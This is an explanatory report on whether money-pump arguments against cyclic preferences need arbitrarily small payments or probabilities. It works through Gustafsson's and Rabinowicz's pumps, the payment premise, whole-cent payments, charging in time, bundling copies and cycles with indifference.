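# Do Money-Pump Arguments Need Arbitrarily Small Payments or Probabilities?

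## How a money pump works and where the payment enters

In decision theory, a money-pump argument aims to show that certain preferences are irrational. It uses a series of trades, called a money pump, each acceptable to anyone with those preferences, that leaves the person paying for something they could have kept for free. The most familiar target is cyclic preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) also builds pumps against other violations of expected utility theory, the theory that a rational agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

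Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because he finds the $1,000 difference large enough to outweigh rank.

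The department head knows all this. He offers Mr. S. the associate professorship in place of the assistant professorship for a small payment, and Mr. S. gives him $25. Mr. S. then pays another $25 for the full professorship. As Mr. S. walks away, the department head calls him back to say that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant professorship, and that this can also be arranged. The story stops there, but if Mr. S. pays another $25, he will have the job he started with and $75 less.

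The scene may not have been the main point in 1955. Davidson and colleagues had already objected that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, since whichever he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show him paying for something he could have kept. Later writers used the example that way, and the department head's remark that "the difference must be worth something to you" became an assumption of the money-pump argument.

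### Preferences, prospects and sourings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another. The notation A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B and is not indifferent between them. Preferences are cyclic when a chain of them leads back to the item it started with, and the shortest cycle in a money-pump argument is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

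The items in the cycle are prospects. Gustafsson defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, where a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery ticket has at least two possible final outcomes, while each of Mr. S.'s contracts is a sure prospect, which has only one.

Cyclic preferences can arise in fairly ordinary ways. In Gustafsson's example, someone cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, so in each case they prefer less sugar for health reasons. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three because they have a sweet tooth. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* discusses a longer cycle about a lawn that lies in people's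 way. Each additional crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so crossing once more always seems better. Yet after enough crossings, the lawn looks so bad that no crossings at all would have been better.

A souring of A, written A−, is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. For example, the full professorship minus $25 is a souring of the full professorship. Money is convenient for such examples, but it isn't essential. Someone who does not care about having more money is not irrational to give it away, so the exploiter would have to worsen something else that person cares about, such as how long they wait for the coffee.

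### The standard pump

Suppose the agent has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and holds A. The exploiter makes three offers in order, and a refusal ends the trading.

1. The agent may swap A for C at no charge. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. The agent may swap C for B at no charge. It prefers B to C, so it accepts.
3. The agent may swap B for A−, which is A with a small payment. If it prefers A− to B, it accepts.

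The agent now has A−. By refusing the first offer it could have kept A, which it prefers.

Only the last trade needs a payment. In Rabinowicz's presentation, the agent pays a small amount ε at every swap, as Mr. S. did, so it must prefer C minus ε to A, B minus 2ε to C minus ε, and A minus 3ε to B minus 2ε. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, drop the first two payments as superfluous, so the arguer has to defend only one comparison, A− ≻ B. Gustafsson derives it from the payment premise, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers some souring of X to Y.

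A money pump requires a payment. An agent that swaps A for C, C for B and B for A without paying anything ends up with A again, as well off as before.

### What foresight changes

So far the agent has treated each offer as if it were the only one it would ever get, which decision theorists call myopic choice. This weakens the argument, because if the exploiter knows about the later offers and the agent does not, the agent may lose only because it knows less, which doesn't show that it is irrational. The argument therefore has to assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. But then, as the philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986, the agent can see where the trades lead and decline them.

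Backward induction is the usual way to make this foresight precise. The agent predicts what it would choose at the last offer, takes that prediction as given when considering the previous offer, and continues back to the first.

At the last offer in the standard pump, the agent would take A−, a slightly worse version of A, because it prefers A− to B. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves the agent with C. Since the agent prefers C to A, it presumably also prefers C to A−, so it would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer thus leads to C, and refusing it leads to A. The agent therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

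The agent might instead have the less natural preference for A− over C. Rabinowicz checked the corresponding case in his version. The agent would then make the second and third trades if it made the first. Knowing this, it compares A− with A at the outset and keeps A, so the exploiter gets nothing either way.

To avoid paying, the agent needs to predict its own choices, not just decide which item to aim for. An agent that sets out to get B without considering what it will do once it has B makes the two free swaps and then pays for the third.

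### A pump that works against foresight

In 1997 Rabinowicz described a money pump that works even against an agent who uses backward induction. It has three stages, and if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage. The agent accepts any trade offered at the last stage, since nothing follows it, and also accepts any trade offered at the second. In the version with a single payment, the agent therefore ends up with A− after three trades if it accepts the first offer, and with B after two trades if it refuses. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts and ends up paying.

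This pump requires the agent to predict what it would do after choices that backward induction counts as irrational. But an agent that has just acted irrationally may have good reason to doubt that it will act rationally from then on, and if it has such doubts, the prediction fails. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this problem. The agent again starts with A, but now accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing it leads to the next offer.

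1. The agent may swap A for A−. In other words, it may pay to keep what it has.
2. If it refuses, it may swap A for B at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap A for C at no charge. If it refuses this too, it keeps A.

Backward induction shows why the agent accepts the offer to swap A for A−, which looks absurd taken alone. If the agent reached the last offer, it would take C, since C ≻ A. The real choice at the offer of B is therefore between B and C, and the agent would take B. So the real choice at the first offer is between A− and B. The agent prefers A−, so it pays and the trading ends. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it would not do so.

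This reasoning does not need the assumption that the agent stays rational after an irrational choice. It is enough that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at every point it can reach by rational choices. Suppose it could rationally refuse both A− and B. It would then still be rational when offered C, and would take it. But it would have foreseen this when it refused B, which it prefers to C, so refusing B would have been irrational. Now suppose it could rationally refuse only A−. It would then take B, and would have foreseen this when it refused A−, which it prefers to B. Refusing A− is therefore irrational too, so the agent has to pay.

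The construction extends to cycles of any length. The exploiter first offers to let the agent pay a little to keep what it has, then offers the other items in the cycle one after another for free.

The pump therefore depends on A− ≻ B, as the standard one did. If the payment is so large that the agent prefers B to A−, the agent refuses the opening offer and takes B at the next one. It has then given up A for something it likes less, which may be a fault of another kind, but it has paid nothing. If the payment is zero, the opening offer is to keep A and stop trading, and the agent loses nothing by accepting.

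The loss need not stay small. Suppose the agent would pay one cent more for the preferred item in each neighbouring pair, however much it was already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then chain the offers together, starting with the most expensive and lowering the price by a cent each time. The same backward reasoning leads the agent to pay over a million dollars for A at the start. The argument against cyclic preferences does not require a large loss, though. Gustafsson, following Schick, answers the complaint that a pump might cost its victim next to nothing by arguing that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

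### What the argument is supposed to establish

A money-pump argument concludes that the preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone actually exploits them. Gustafsson requires only that the agent would end up paying in some possible situation, and he places the fault in the structure of the preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, paying is sensible given what the agent expects of itself, but its cyclic preferences prevent it from keeping A for free. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, similarly treats Mr. S.'s vulnerability as a sign of the defect in his preferences rather than the defect itself. He cites a parallel remark by the philosopher David Lewis about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are incoherent. Lewis observed that few people try to exploit others this way and that one can always refuse their bets,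 but that the probabilities are incoherent regardless.

Philosophers dispute other steps of the argument too. Some hold that a resolute agent could stick to a plan, and others that A− changes its character once the agent could have had A. Rabinowicz himself doubts that exploitability proves irrationality. These disputes arise even when the exploiter has a suitable payment.

The difficulty about the payment comes earlier, when the exploiter has to supply an A− (A minus the payment) that the agent still prefers to B. If a dollar is too much, the exploiter can try a cent. But *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online forum post, objects that "payments of arbitrarily low value need not exist". The exploiter might then propose a lottery in which the agent pays a dollar only with some tiny probability. The post replies that arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either, because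 someone has to produce the event by physical means.

An agent might have the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A but find every available payment too large to make for any swap in the cycle. If it judges each trade separately, it will swap around the cycle for free any number of times but refuse every trade that requires a payment. Does the money-pump argument still give any reason to call its preferences irrational?

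## How small the payment must be

How small the payment must be depends on the payment premise, which Gustafsson calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference and for which he cites Hansson (1993). Under this premise, if X ≻ Y, then X ≻ X− ≻ Y for some souring X− of X. Gustafsson treats the premise as a requirement of rationality, so by his standard someone who prefers X to Y but does not prefer any souring of X to Y is irrational, even if their preferences contain no cycle.

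The premise doesn't specify an amount, and the amount can differ from one preference to the next. Someone might pay up to $500 to have A rather than B, but less than a cent to have B rather than C. The payment also doesn't have to exist. Gustafsson says the prospects in the premise exist only as possibilities, in reply to the objection that it may seem strange for a requirement of rationality to imply anything about what exists. So the payment could be half a cent even where nobody mints half-cent coins.

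The payment premise's name makes it easy to confuse with Continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. According to Continuity, if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B. Continuity is about small changes in probability, while the payment premise is about small, certain losses.

Neither Continuity nor the payment premise implies the other. Someone who cares only about how many coins they have, and ranks lotteries by the expected number, satisfies Continuity. But they prefer five coins to four, and every souring of five coins leaves them with four or fewer, so they violate the payment premise. Now suppose someone refuses any added risk of death for money but otherwise always prefers more money. If money is infinitely divisible, they satisfy the payment premise, because they would give up a dollar for a safer option, and they would still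 prefer $2 to $1 if they had to pay 50 cents for it. But they violate Continuity, because they prefer $1 for certain to any lottery between $2 and death.

Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences does not use Continuity. This helps his case, because Continuity is the one axiom of expected utility theory that he cannot defend with a full money-pump argument.

### One agent, every agent and infinitely small payments

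When *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist, it is easy to run together three claims:

- A given agent would make some positive payment for something it prefers.
- No positive payment is small enough for every possible agent, so smaller and smaller payments have to be available.
- There is an infinitely small payment, which is more than nothing but less than any fraction of a cent.

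To pump one agent, the exploiter needs only a payment that this agent would make, and may not have to work out the amount. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) describes an ice cream seller who offers Jones a pint of strawberry in exchange for her pint of vanilla and any payment she likes, "so long as she pays something". Dougherty assumes that Jones's preference for strawberry is not negligible, so she can choose a price low enough to make the trade worthwhile, unless every price she is able to pay is too high.

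An argument that no rational agent has cyclic preferences has to work on every agent with such preferences. Suppose there is an endless series of agents with the same cycle. For the swap in the cycle they would pay most for, the first agent would pay anything below one cent, the second anything below half a cent, the third anything below a third of a cent, and so on. A payment of a thousandth of a cent works on the first 999 agents and fails on all the others. Any other fixed amount also fails from some point on. Pumping every one of these agents with money alone therefore requires payments smaller than any given positive amount. The forum post denies that such payments exist.

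But the arguer still doesn't need an infinitely small payment. Half of a thousandth of a cent works on the thousandth agent and half of a millionth of a cent works on the millionth, and both are ordinary positive amounts. An infinitely small payment would work on every agent, but the argument doesn't require a single payment that does, because the exploiter deals with each agent separately and can choose a new payment each time.

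The payment doesn't have to be available where the agent lives. Gustafsson requires only that the agent would pay in some possible situation, because he assumes that rationality does not depend on luck. An agent that would pay half a cent therefore does not become rational because it lives among people who use only whole cents. If an agent would pay nothing in any possible situation, no pump works on it. It still violates the payment premise, but then the premise alone, without any trades, implies that its preferences are irrational.

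### Charging on one link of the cycle

Even if the exploiter must use whole cents, a cent has to be small enough for only one preference in the cycle, because a pump needs only one payment.

An agent's margin for A over B is the upper limit on what it would pay to have A rather than B. With a margin of 1.4 cents, it would pay any amount below 1.4 cents. One has to define margins directly by what the agent would pay, because no utility function can produce the margins of an agent with cyclic preferences. If the agent had a utility function measured in cents, each margin would be the difference between two utilities. The three differences in the cycle would be u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A), which always add up to zero, but a cyclic agent's three margins are all positive.

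Take an agent with these margins:

| Preference | Margin | Would it pay 1 cent? |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 cents | No |
| B over C | 0.3 cents | No |
| C over A | 1.4 cents | Yes |

The standard pump from the previous section fails here, because it charges the agent for swapping B for A. The agent would pay only 0.2 cents for that, so it keeps B and its money. But the exploiter can choose a situation in which the agent starts with C:

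1. The agent swaps C for B at no charge.
2. It swaps B for A at no charge.
3. It swaps A for C and pays one cent.

The agent now has C again and one cent less. Its margins of 0.2 and 0.3 cents don't stop the pump, since the agent will make a free swap for any positive margin. The smallest available payment only has to be less than the widest margin.

The same change works against an agent with foresight. In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter first offers to let the agent keep C for a cent, then offers A and then B for free. The agent predicts that it would take A if it refused the first offer. It prefers C minus a cent to A, so it pays.

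The exploiter can do this even when the agent starts with A, by asking for one cent in each of the three offers. Accepting any offer ends the trading, so the agent pays at most once.

1. The agent may pay a cent to keep A.
2. If it refuses, it may swap A for B and pay a cent.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap A for C and pay a cent. If it refuses this too, it keeps A for free.

The agent would accept the last offer, because it would pay up to 1.4 cents to have C rather than A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B minus a cent and C minus a cent, and it would take B. So at the first offer it compares A minus a cent with B minus a cent, and it pays a cent to keep A. This assumes that being a cent poorer whichever item it gets does not change which item it prefers. The last offer is the only one at which the agent compares an item with a payment to an item without one.

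Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extract a million dollars with a chain of offers that raises the price by a cent at every link. This agent would not pay an extra cent at every link, but the chain still works if the price rises only when the agent swaps A for C. The exploiter then needs three offers for each cent, or about 300 million offers instead of about 100 million. The agent's margins must also stay the same however much it has already paid.

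A forum post, *Money pumping*, weakens the condition further. The agent may be indifferent to every trade in the series except one, and the exploiter can charge a tiny amount for that one. This version relies on the agent accepting the other trades, which an indifferent agent might refuse.

Economists usually ask how much money someone could extract in total, which they calculate by adding up the gaps around the cycle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example of a consumer who makes three purchases at different prices. The consumer buys bundle 1 for 11 when bundle 2 would have cost 8, bundle 2 for 9 when bundle 3 would have cost 8, and bundle 3 for 15 when bundle 1 would have cost 12. The gaps of 3, 1 and 3 add up to 7. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) interprets such a sum as the earnings of a trader who, at each set of prices, sells the consumer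 the bundle they chose and buys another bundle in the cycle from them. The trader ends up with the same stock as before. The calculation needs only prices and purchases, so it also works for consumers without a utility function.

The margins in the table add up to 1.9 cents. An exploiter who could charge any fraction of a cent could take almost that much each round, while one who charges only whole cents gets one cent. If the widest margin were 0.9 cents, the three would add up to 1.4 cents, but the exploiter who charges whole cents would get nothing, because the agent would not pay a cent for any single swap.

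Some pumps do need a payment on every link. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested that cyclic agents could protect themselves by self-regulation. Roughly, they would avoid, where possible, any option that might lead to a result they would not have picked in a direct choice among all available plans. Gustafsson thinks the reasoning behind the Upfront Money Pump defeats this policy too, but he also offers a separate pump for self-regulating agents.

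In that pump, the agent holds a gamble with a one-third chance each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to let it keep the gamble for one payment. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the result and then offers, for two payments, to swap the item the agent got for the one it prefers. The agent would accept whatever the result, so refusing gives it the same chances of A, B and C at twice the cost. It therefore pays once at the start. Self-regulation does not help, because the agent would not have directly chosen the gamble with either one or two payments, and it can't avoid both.

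Here the agent must be willing to make two payments on each of the three links. With the margins in the table, each payment must be less than 0.1 cents, so one-cent coins are far too large. Someone who accepts self-regulation as a defence against the Upfront Money Pump can therefore demand much smaller payments than someone who rejects it.

### From preferring to paying

So far the agent has been willing to pay something for whatever it prefers, but this need not be so. Someone might always choose tea over coffee when they have to take one, yet refuse to pay a cent to exchange a coffee for a tea. This is consistent, because tea minus a cent is a different option from tea. In the forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings*, one commenter who defends money-pump arguments accepts that it is a substantive assumption that the preferred option would still be preferred if it were slightly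 worse.

A person can refuse to pay a cent without violating the payment premise, because they may prefer tea by less than a cent and would then accept some smaller loss. They violate the premise only if they refuse every possible loss, however small.

An agent might do this because it prefers never to pay for anything. Gustafsson cites a 2014 footnote by Ahmed as an example of this response and calls such responses trivial. He replies that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps a minimal one, that they would pay.

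This is plausible for most preferences. Suppose Mr. S. said he preferred the full professorship because of its rank, but would rather take the associate professorship than spend one extra second signing the contract for the full one. It would be hard to believe he cared about rank. If he objects only to handing over money, the exploiter can ask for a little of his time instead.

But Gustafsson does not derive the margin from anything more basic, and a preference might be a mere tie-breaker. Someone might prefer a blue cup to a green one only if the two cups are otherwise exactly equal. They would then take the green cup if choosing the blue one meant any loss at all. They prefer blue in a direct choice, but they have no margin. Calling this preference irrational requires the payment premise, which the objector rejects. So I think the reply about margins is convincing only for someone who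 gives each preference some weight against other things they care about.

Transaction costs raise a more practical difficulty, since trading takes time and trouble. Suppose that the agent in the table would pay 0.25 cents to avoid the trouble of a trade, but only 0.2 cents to have A instead of B. It would then refuse to swap B for A even if the exploiter charged nothing, and the series of three swaps would fail.

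The Upfront Money Pump still works with a one-cent price on every offer. At the last offer, swapping A for C costs the agent one cent plus trouble equivalent to 0.25 cents. The total of 1.25 cents is less than its margin of 1.4 cents, so it would accept. At the two earlier offers, the agent expects to pay one cent and go through one trade whether it accepts or refuses, so these costs cancel out and it chooses based on the items alone. It therefore pays to keep A, as before. Transaction costs protect this agent only if the trouble and the smallest payment together come to at least 1.4 cents.

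The trouble of trading is also a loss in itself. Even if the exploiter charged nothing, the same reasoning would lead the agent to make a trade to keep A, when it could have kept A without any trouble. Nobody would profit, but the agent would still have given up something it cares about.

### A money pump in points

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview in which Sarah Lichtenstein takes a college student through a money pump. The student had been comparing two bets:

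- Bet A gives an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.
- Bet B gives a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.

On average, the bets pay almost the same, about 385 points for Bet A and 386 for Bet B. The student chose Bet B all three times he had to pick one. But when he put a price on each bet, he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for Bet A and 400 points each time for Bet B.

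Lichtenstein first asks whether he would give her 550 points for Bet A, and he agrees that this would be reasonable. She then offers him Bet B in exchange for Bet A, and he accepts because he considers Bet B "a sure thing". Finally, she offers to buy Bet B for 401 points, one more than his price, and he says "Well certainly". He has no bet left and is down 149 points. He laughs and asks how many times they are going to do this.

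The student concedes that his answers don't fit together, but he has trouble changing any of them. Lichtenstein points out that he could lower his price for Bet A to 399 points. He replies that he would do that only to look rational, since 399 is not what the bet is worth to him. He considers choosing Bet A instead, but says he would still be happier playing Bet B.

The interview shows that a real person can accept each step of a money pump after hearing the terms. It is weaker evidence that people will pay for whatever they prefer, because Lichtenstein never asks the student to pay for swapping Bet A for Bet B. He could have refused to pay even one point for that swap and still lost 149 points. The pump does not need a separate payment because the loss comes from the difference between the two prices he had named. A cycle of three jobs or three cups of coffee includes no such prices, so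 the exploiter has to find a payment that the agent will accept.

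## Choosing the payment when money comes in units

Suppose the smallest coin is one cent and the agent's margins are 0.2 cents for A over B, 0.3 cents for B over C and 0.9 cents for C over A. The agent would pay something for each trade in the cycle, but never a whole cent, so choosing the trade with the widest margin no longer helps the exploiter. The exploiter can still charge in something more finely divisible than coins, or enlarge the goods until a cent is a small price for them.

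### Charging something other than money

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* concedes that if a dollar is too much, the exploiter can look for something less valuable. It need not be money, since any souring will do. Rabinowicz makes the related point that an expression such as A − ε stands for a pair consisting of an item and a payment, rather than a literal subtraction, and that the agent ranks these pairs. The second member can be a wait, a chore or a chip in the cup.

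Suppose the agent values its time at $18 an hour, or half a cent a second. Its margin of 0.9 cents for C over A is then worth 1.8 seconds of its time. The exploiter in the Upfront Money Pump can therefore ask for a one-second wait instead of a cent, and the agent will wait to keep the C it already had.

Waiting makes the agent worse off but doesn't benefit the exploiter. This may matter, because Gustafsson does not treat every avoidable loss as a sign of irrationality. In some endless series of trades, even choices based on clearly rational preferences can leave an agent worse off than other choices would have. Gustafsson is separately worried by agents who give an exploiter something for nothing. The exploiter can get such a benefit by asking for a second of useful work, such as holding a door open, instead of a second of waiting.

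Economists have a similar problem when they test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent. Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, give an example with two goods that shops sell only in whole units:

| Day | Prices of the two goods | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 3 | One of the first, two of the second | 10 | 8 |
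| 2 | 5 and 2 | Two of the first | 10 | 9 |

Each day the shopper passes over a cheaper bundle that they choose on the other day. If the goods were finely divisible, this would be inconsistent, because the shopper could have bought the cheaper bundle and a little more of one of the goods. If the goods come only in whole units, the choices can be consistent, because the shopper may like the two bundles equally and the money saved by buying the cheaper one is never enough for another unit of either good.

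This explanation fails if the shopper can also buy something divisible that they always want more of. The shopper would then do better to buy the cheaper bundle and spend the change on the divisible good. Polisson and Quah prove that one such good is enough to restore the usual test of consistency, even if the economist never observes how much of it the shopper buys. They assume that the amount of the divisible good doesn't affect how the shopper ranks the other bundles.

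Their result is about shoppers who maximise a utility function, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent with cyclic preferences. But the exploiter is in a similar position. If the agent also cares about something divisible, such as time, the exploiter can charge in that, even though coins and cups of coffee come in whole units. The exploiter only has to check that the charge doesn't change the item in other ways, as a wait would if the coffee went cold.

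### Agents who care only about discrete things

Gustafsson acknowledges that the payment premise seems to imply that rational agents cannot care only about discrete things, such as money in its smallest denomination or the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. Suppose someone cares only about pleasure they can notice. Cooling their coffee by a hundredth of a degree is not a souring, because they do not care about it. Cooling it until they notice takes away at least one step of pleasure, which may be too large a loss. It seems harsh to call them irrational just for caring only about noticeable pleasure. Gustafsson suggests weakening the premise so that a chance of a loss can replace a certain loss.

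The exploiter may not need that weaker premise, because some agents who care only about discrete things still accept certain losses. Rabinowicz explains that one of the simplest sources of cyclic preferences is a majority rule, under which an agent prefers whichever option is better in more respects. Suppose an agent uses this rule to compare three flats, which it rates in whole stars from one to four.

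| Flat | Location | Size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Flat A beats B on location and quiet, B beats C on location and size, and C beats A on size and quiet, so the agent's preferences are cyclic. If A lost a star for location or quiet, the agent would no longer prefer it to B. But A already loses to B on size. If the exploiter keeps the storage cupboard and A drops to one star for size, A still beats B on location and quiet. This smaller A is a souring of A that the agent prefers to B, so the Upfront Money Pump works without fine divisions.

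Rabinowicz also describes a cycle of 100 options compared in 100 respects, in which each option beats the one before it in 99 respects. The exploiter could worsen an option so much that it loses in 48 of those 99, and the option would still win by 51 to 49.

Discrete concerns therefore protect an agent from the money pump only if the smallest possible loss in any respect would undo each preference in the cycle. This could be true of an agent that cares only about which cup it has and how many whole cents it owns.

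### Trading many copies at once

The exploiter can respond to that agent by trying to make the cups worth more. This argument is original to this report, not Gustafsson's, so its assumptions need some care.

Suppose the agent's margin for one A over one B is 0.01 cents. If its margins add up, its margin for 100 copies of A over 100 copies of B is one cent. The agent pays only amounts below its margin, so it would refuse to pay a cent for that swap. With 101 copies, the margin is 1.01 cents and the agent would pay a cent. In general, if the smallest payment is u and the widest margin is m, the exploiter needs more than u/m copies.

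The agent at the start of this section has a margin of 0.9 cents for C over A, so two copies are enough. It would pay up to 1.8 cents to have two Cs rather than two As, so in the Upfront Money Pump it pays a cent to keep two Cs.

This assumes that the agent's preferences over pairs of items form the same cycle as its preferences over single items, and that its margin for two copies is twice its margin for one. The arguer cannot derive the second assumption from what the agent would pay for single copies. Even if the agent would pay 1/101 of a cent for each replacement when 101 Bs are replaced with As one at a time, this gives only a chain of preferences from 101 Bs to 101 As minus a cent. To conclude that the agent prefers the end of the chain to the beginning, the arguer has to assume that the agent's preferences are transitive along the chain, even though they are not transitive in general.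 The arguer therefore has to make a further assumption, that the agent's margins add up, and this may be false.

It is most plausible when the copies do not affect each other. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 cents a cup could sign a contract for one cup every morning for 101 days, and might well pay a cent to have tea written into it. In other cases the assumption fails:

- **The agent can use only one copy.** Mr. S. cannot hold 101 full professorships, so his preferences among single jobs do not give the exploiter anything to multiply.
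- **Each extra copy matters less.** If the second copy adds half as much to the margin as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on, a margin of 0.01 cents for one copy never grows to 0.02 cents. No number of copies justifies paying a cent.
- **Small differences become noticeable together.** Suppose lamp A is imperceptibly dimmer than lamp B but uses less power. Someone buying one lamp prefers A. Someone lighting a hall with 101 lamps may notice the difference and prefer B, so the preference has reversed.
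- **The copies interfere with each other.** Rabinowicz, citing Schick and the philosopher G. E. Moore, notes that a whole made of valuable parts need not be valuable, and that adding a valuable part can even lower its value.

A similar difficulty arises for Dutch books. An online post, *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, describes someone who has made a large bet that she will buy no more bets that day, and so may refuse a further bet that she would otherwise consider a bargain. The post also mentions the "package principle objection", that an agent who cares about the net result of all her transactions may have no reason to make every trade that looks good in isolation. The exploiter who sells goods in bulk avoids one part of this problem, since the agent can judge the bundle as a whole. But her judgement of the bundle may differ from what her judgement of single items would suggest.

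Bundling also cannot create a margin where there is none. If the agent prefers a blue cup to a green one only as a tie-breaker, it may also prefer 101 blue cups to 101 green ones only as a tie-breaker. If the margin is extremely small, the exploiter needs an extremely large number of goods. An agent with a margin of a billionth of a cent per cup would pay a cent only for more than a billion cups.

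### Cycles that include indifference

So far the agent has had a strict preference on every link, but it can also be indifferent on one. For example, it may prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between C and A (A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A). These preferences are not cyclic in the sense used so far, but they still violate transitivity, the axiom that if an agent likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

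An indifferent agent might refuse to swap A for C, so *Money pumping* suggests adding "a tiny trinket" to each such trade and recovering the trinkets later. According to the post, this does not work for some odd preferences. Even where it works, it makes the smallest coin a bigger obstacle, because the exploiter has to recover the value of the trinkets before making a profit.

Let u be the smallest payment, and suppose a bonus of u is enough to make the agent accept a swap it is indifferent about. If one link is indifferent, the exploiter gives away u, so the payments on the two strict links have to total at least 2u to leave the agent with a loss. If two links are indifferent, the exploiter gives away 2u and must collect at least 3u on the only strict link. In whole cents, the requirements are:

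| Indifferent links | Bonuses | Least the exploiter must collect | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 cent | Any one link |
| One | 1 cent | 2 cents | The two strict links together |
| Two | 2 cents | 3 cents | The only strict link |

With one indifferent link, the exploiter profits if the margins on the two strict links are 1.4 and 1.2 cents, because the agent pays one cent on each. The exploiter also profits if the margins are 2.1 and 0.3 cents, because the agent pays two cents on the first strict link. Margins of 1.4 and 0.9 cents add up to 2.3 cents but are not enough, because the exploiter can collect only one cent, which just covers the bonus on the indifferent link.

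The figures are the same for an agent with foresight. Gustafsson sours the items until every link is strict and then uses the Upfront Money Pump. From A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A he derives the cycle B ≻ C− ≻ A− ≻ B. The agent is indifferent between C and A but has to prefer C− to A−, so the exploiter must take less from C than from A. In whole cents, the exploiter must take at least one cent from C and two from A. The exploiter must then take one more cent in the pump, so the agent must prefer A minus three cents to B.

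Bundling can help here too. If the agent is also indifferent between bundles of the items, one cent is still a large enough bonus for a whole bundle, while the margin on the strict link grows with the number of copies. With two indifferent links and a margin of 0.2 cents per copy on the third, 16 copies give a margin of 3.2 cents, which is enough to collect three cents.

All of this assumes that a small bonus breaks an agent's indifference, so that an agent indifferent between X and Y prefers X to any souring of Y. Gustafsson objected to this assumption in *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (2010). For example, someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and prefer the free Boston trip to the same trip for $1, but still be indifferent between the free Austin trip and the $1 Boston trip. These preferences seem reasonable to many people and are an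 alleged counterexample to transitivity. Anyone who rules them out by assuming that a dollar must break the indifference has assumed part of what the money pump was supposed to prove.

Stubborn indifference also increases the amount an exploiter must collect. If the agent is indifferent at one link and would need a $5 bonus to change destination there, the exploiter would have to collect at least $5.01 on the other two links. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson adds that such an agent is vulnerable to a different pump, which he designed for agents who cannot rank some of their options.

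### Removing the bonus with dominance

Another way to avoid the bonus is to combine several comparisons so that the agent isn't indifferent at any link in the cycle. Rabinowicz recounts an example by the philosopher George Schumm with three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The agent can distinguish only shades that differ enough. It prefers the red ball in the first box to the one in the third, the green ball in the third to the one in the second, and the blue ball in the second to the one in the first. It sees no other differences between balls of the same colour. Each box is therefore better than another on one colour and tied with it on the other two, so the agent's preferences among the boxes form a strict cycle.

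But this requires the agent to have the same kind of intransitive preference for all three colours. Gustafsson's 2010 method replaces the colours with events, so that a single intransitive preference is enough. Suppose A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, and let the roll of a die determine which item each gamble pays:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

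If the die shows 1 or 2, G1 gives A and G2 gives B, so G1 is better. On any other roll, the agent is indifferent between their outcomes. Gustafsson assumes a dominance principle, under which an agent prefers a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. The agent therefore prefers G1 to G2. It likewise prefers G2 to G3, because G2 is better on a 5 or 6, and G3 to G1, because G3 is better on a 3 or 4. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the exploiter can pump the agent without giving a bonus.

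The exploiter still needs one payment, and a cent charged for certain may be too much. If the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, its margin for G1 over G2 is only a third of its margin for A over B, so the margin for A over B would have to exceed three cents, as with the bonuses. But the exploiter can collect the cent only if the die shows 1 or 2. If the agent would pay a cent to have A rather than B, G1 with this charge is still better than G2 on those rolls and equally good on the others, so the agent prefers it by dominance alone.

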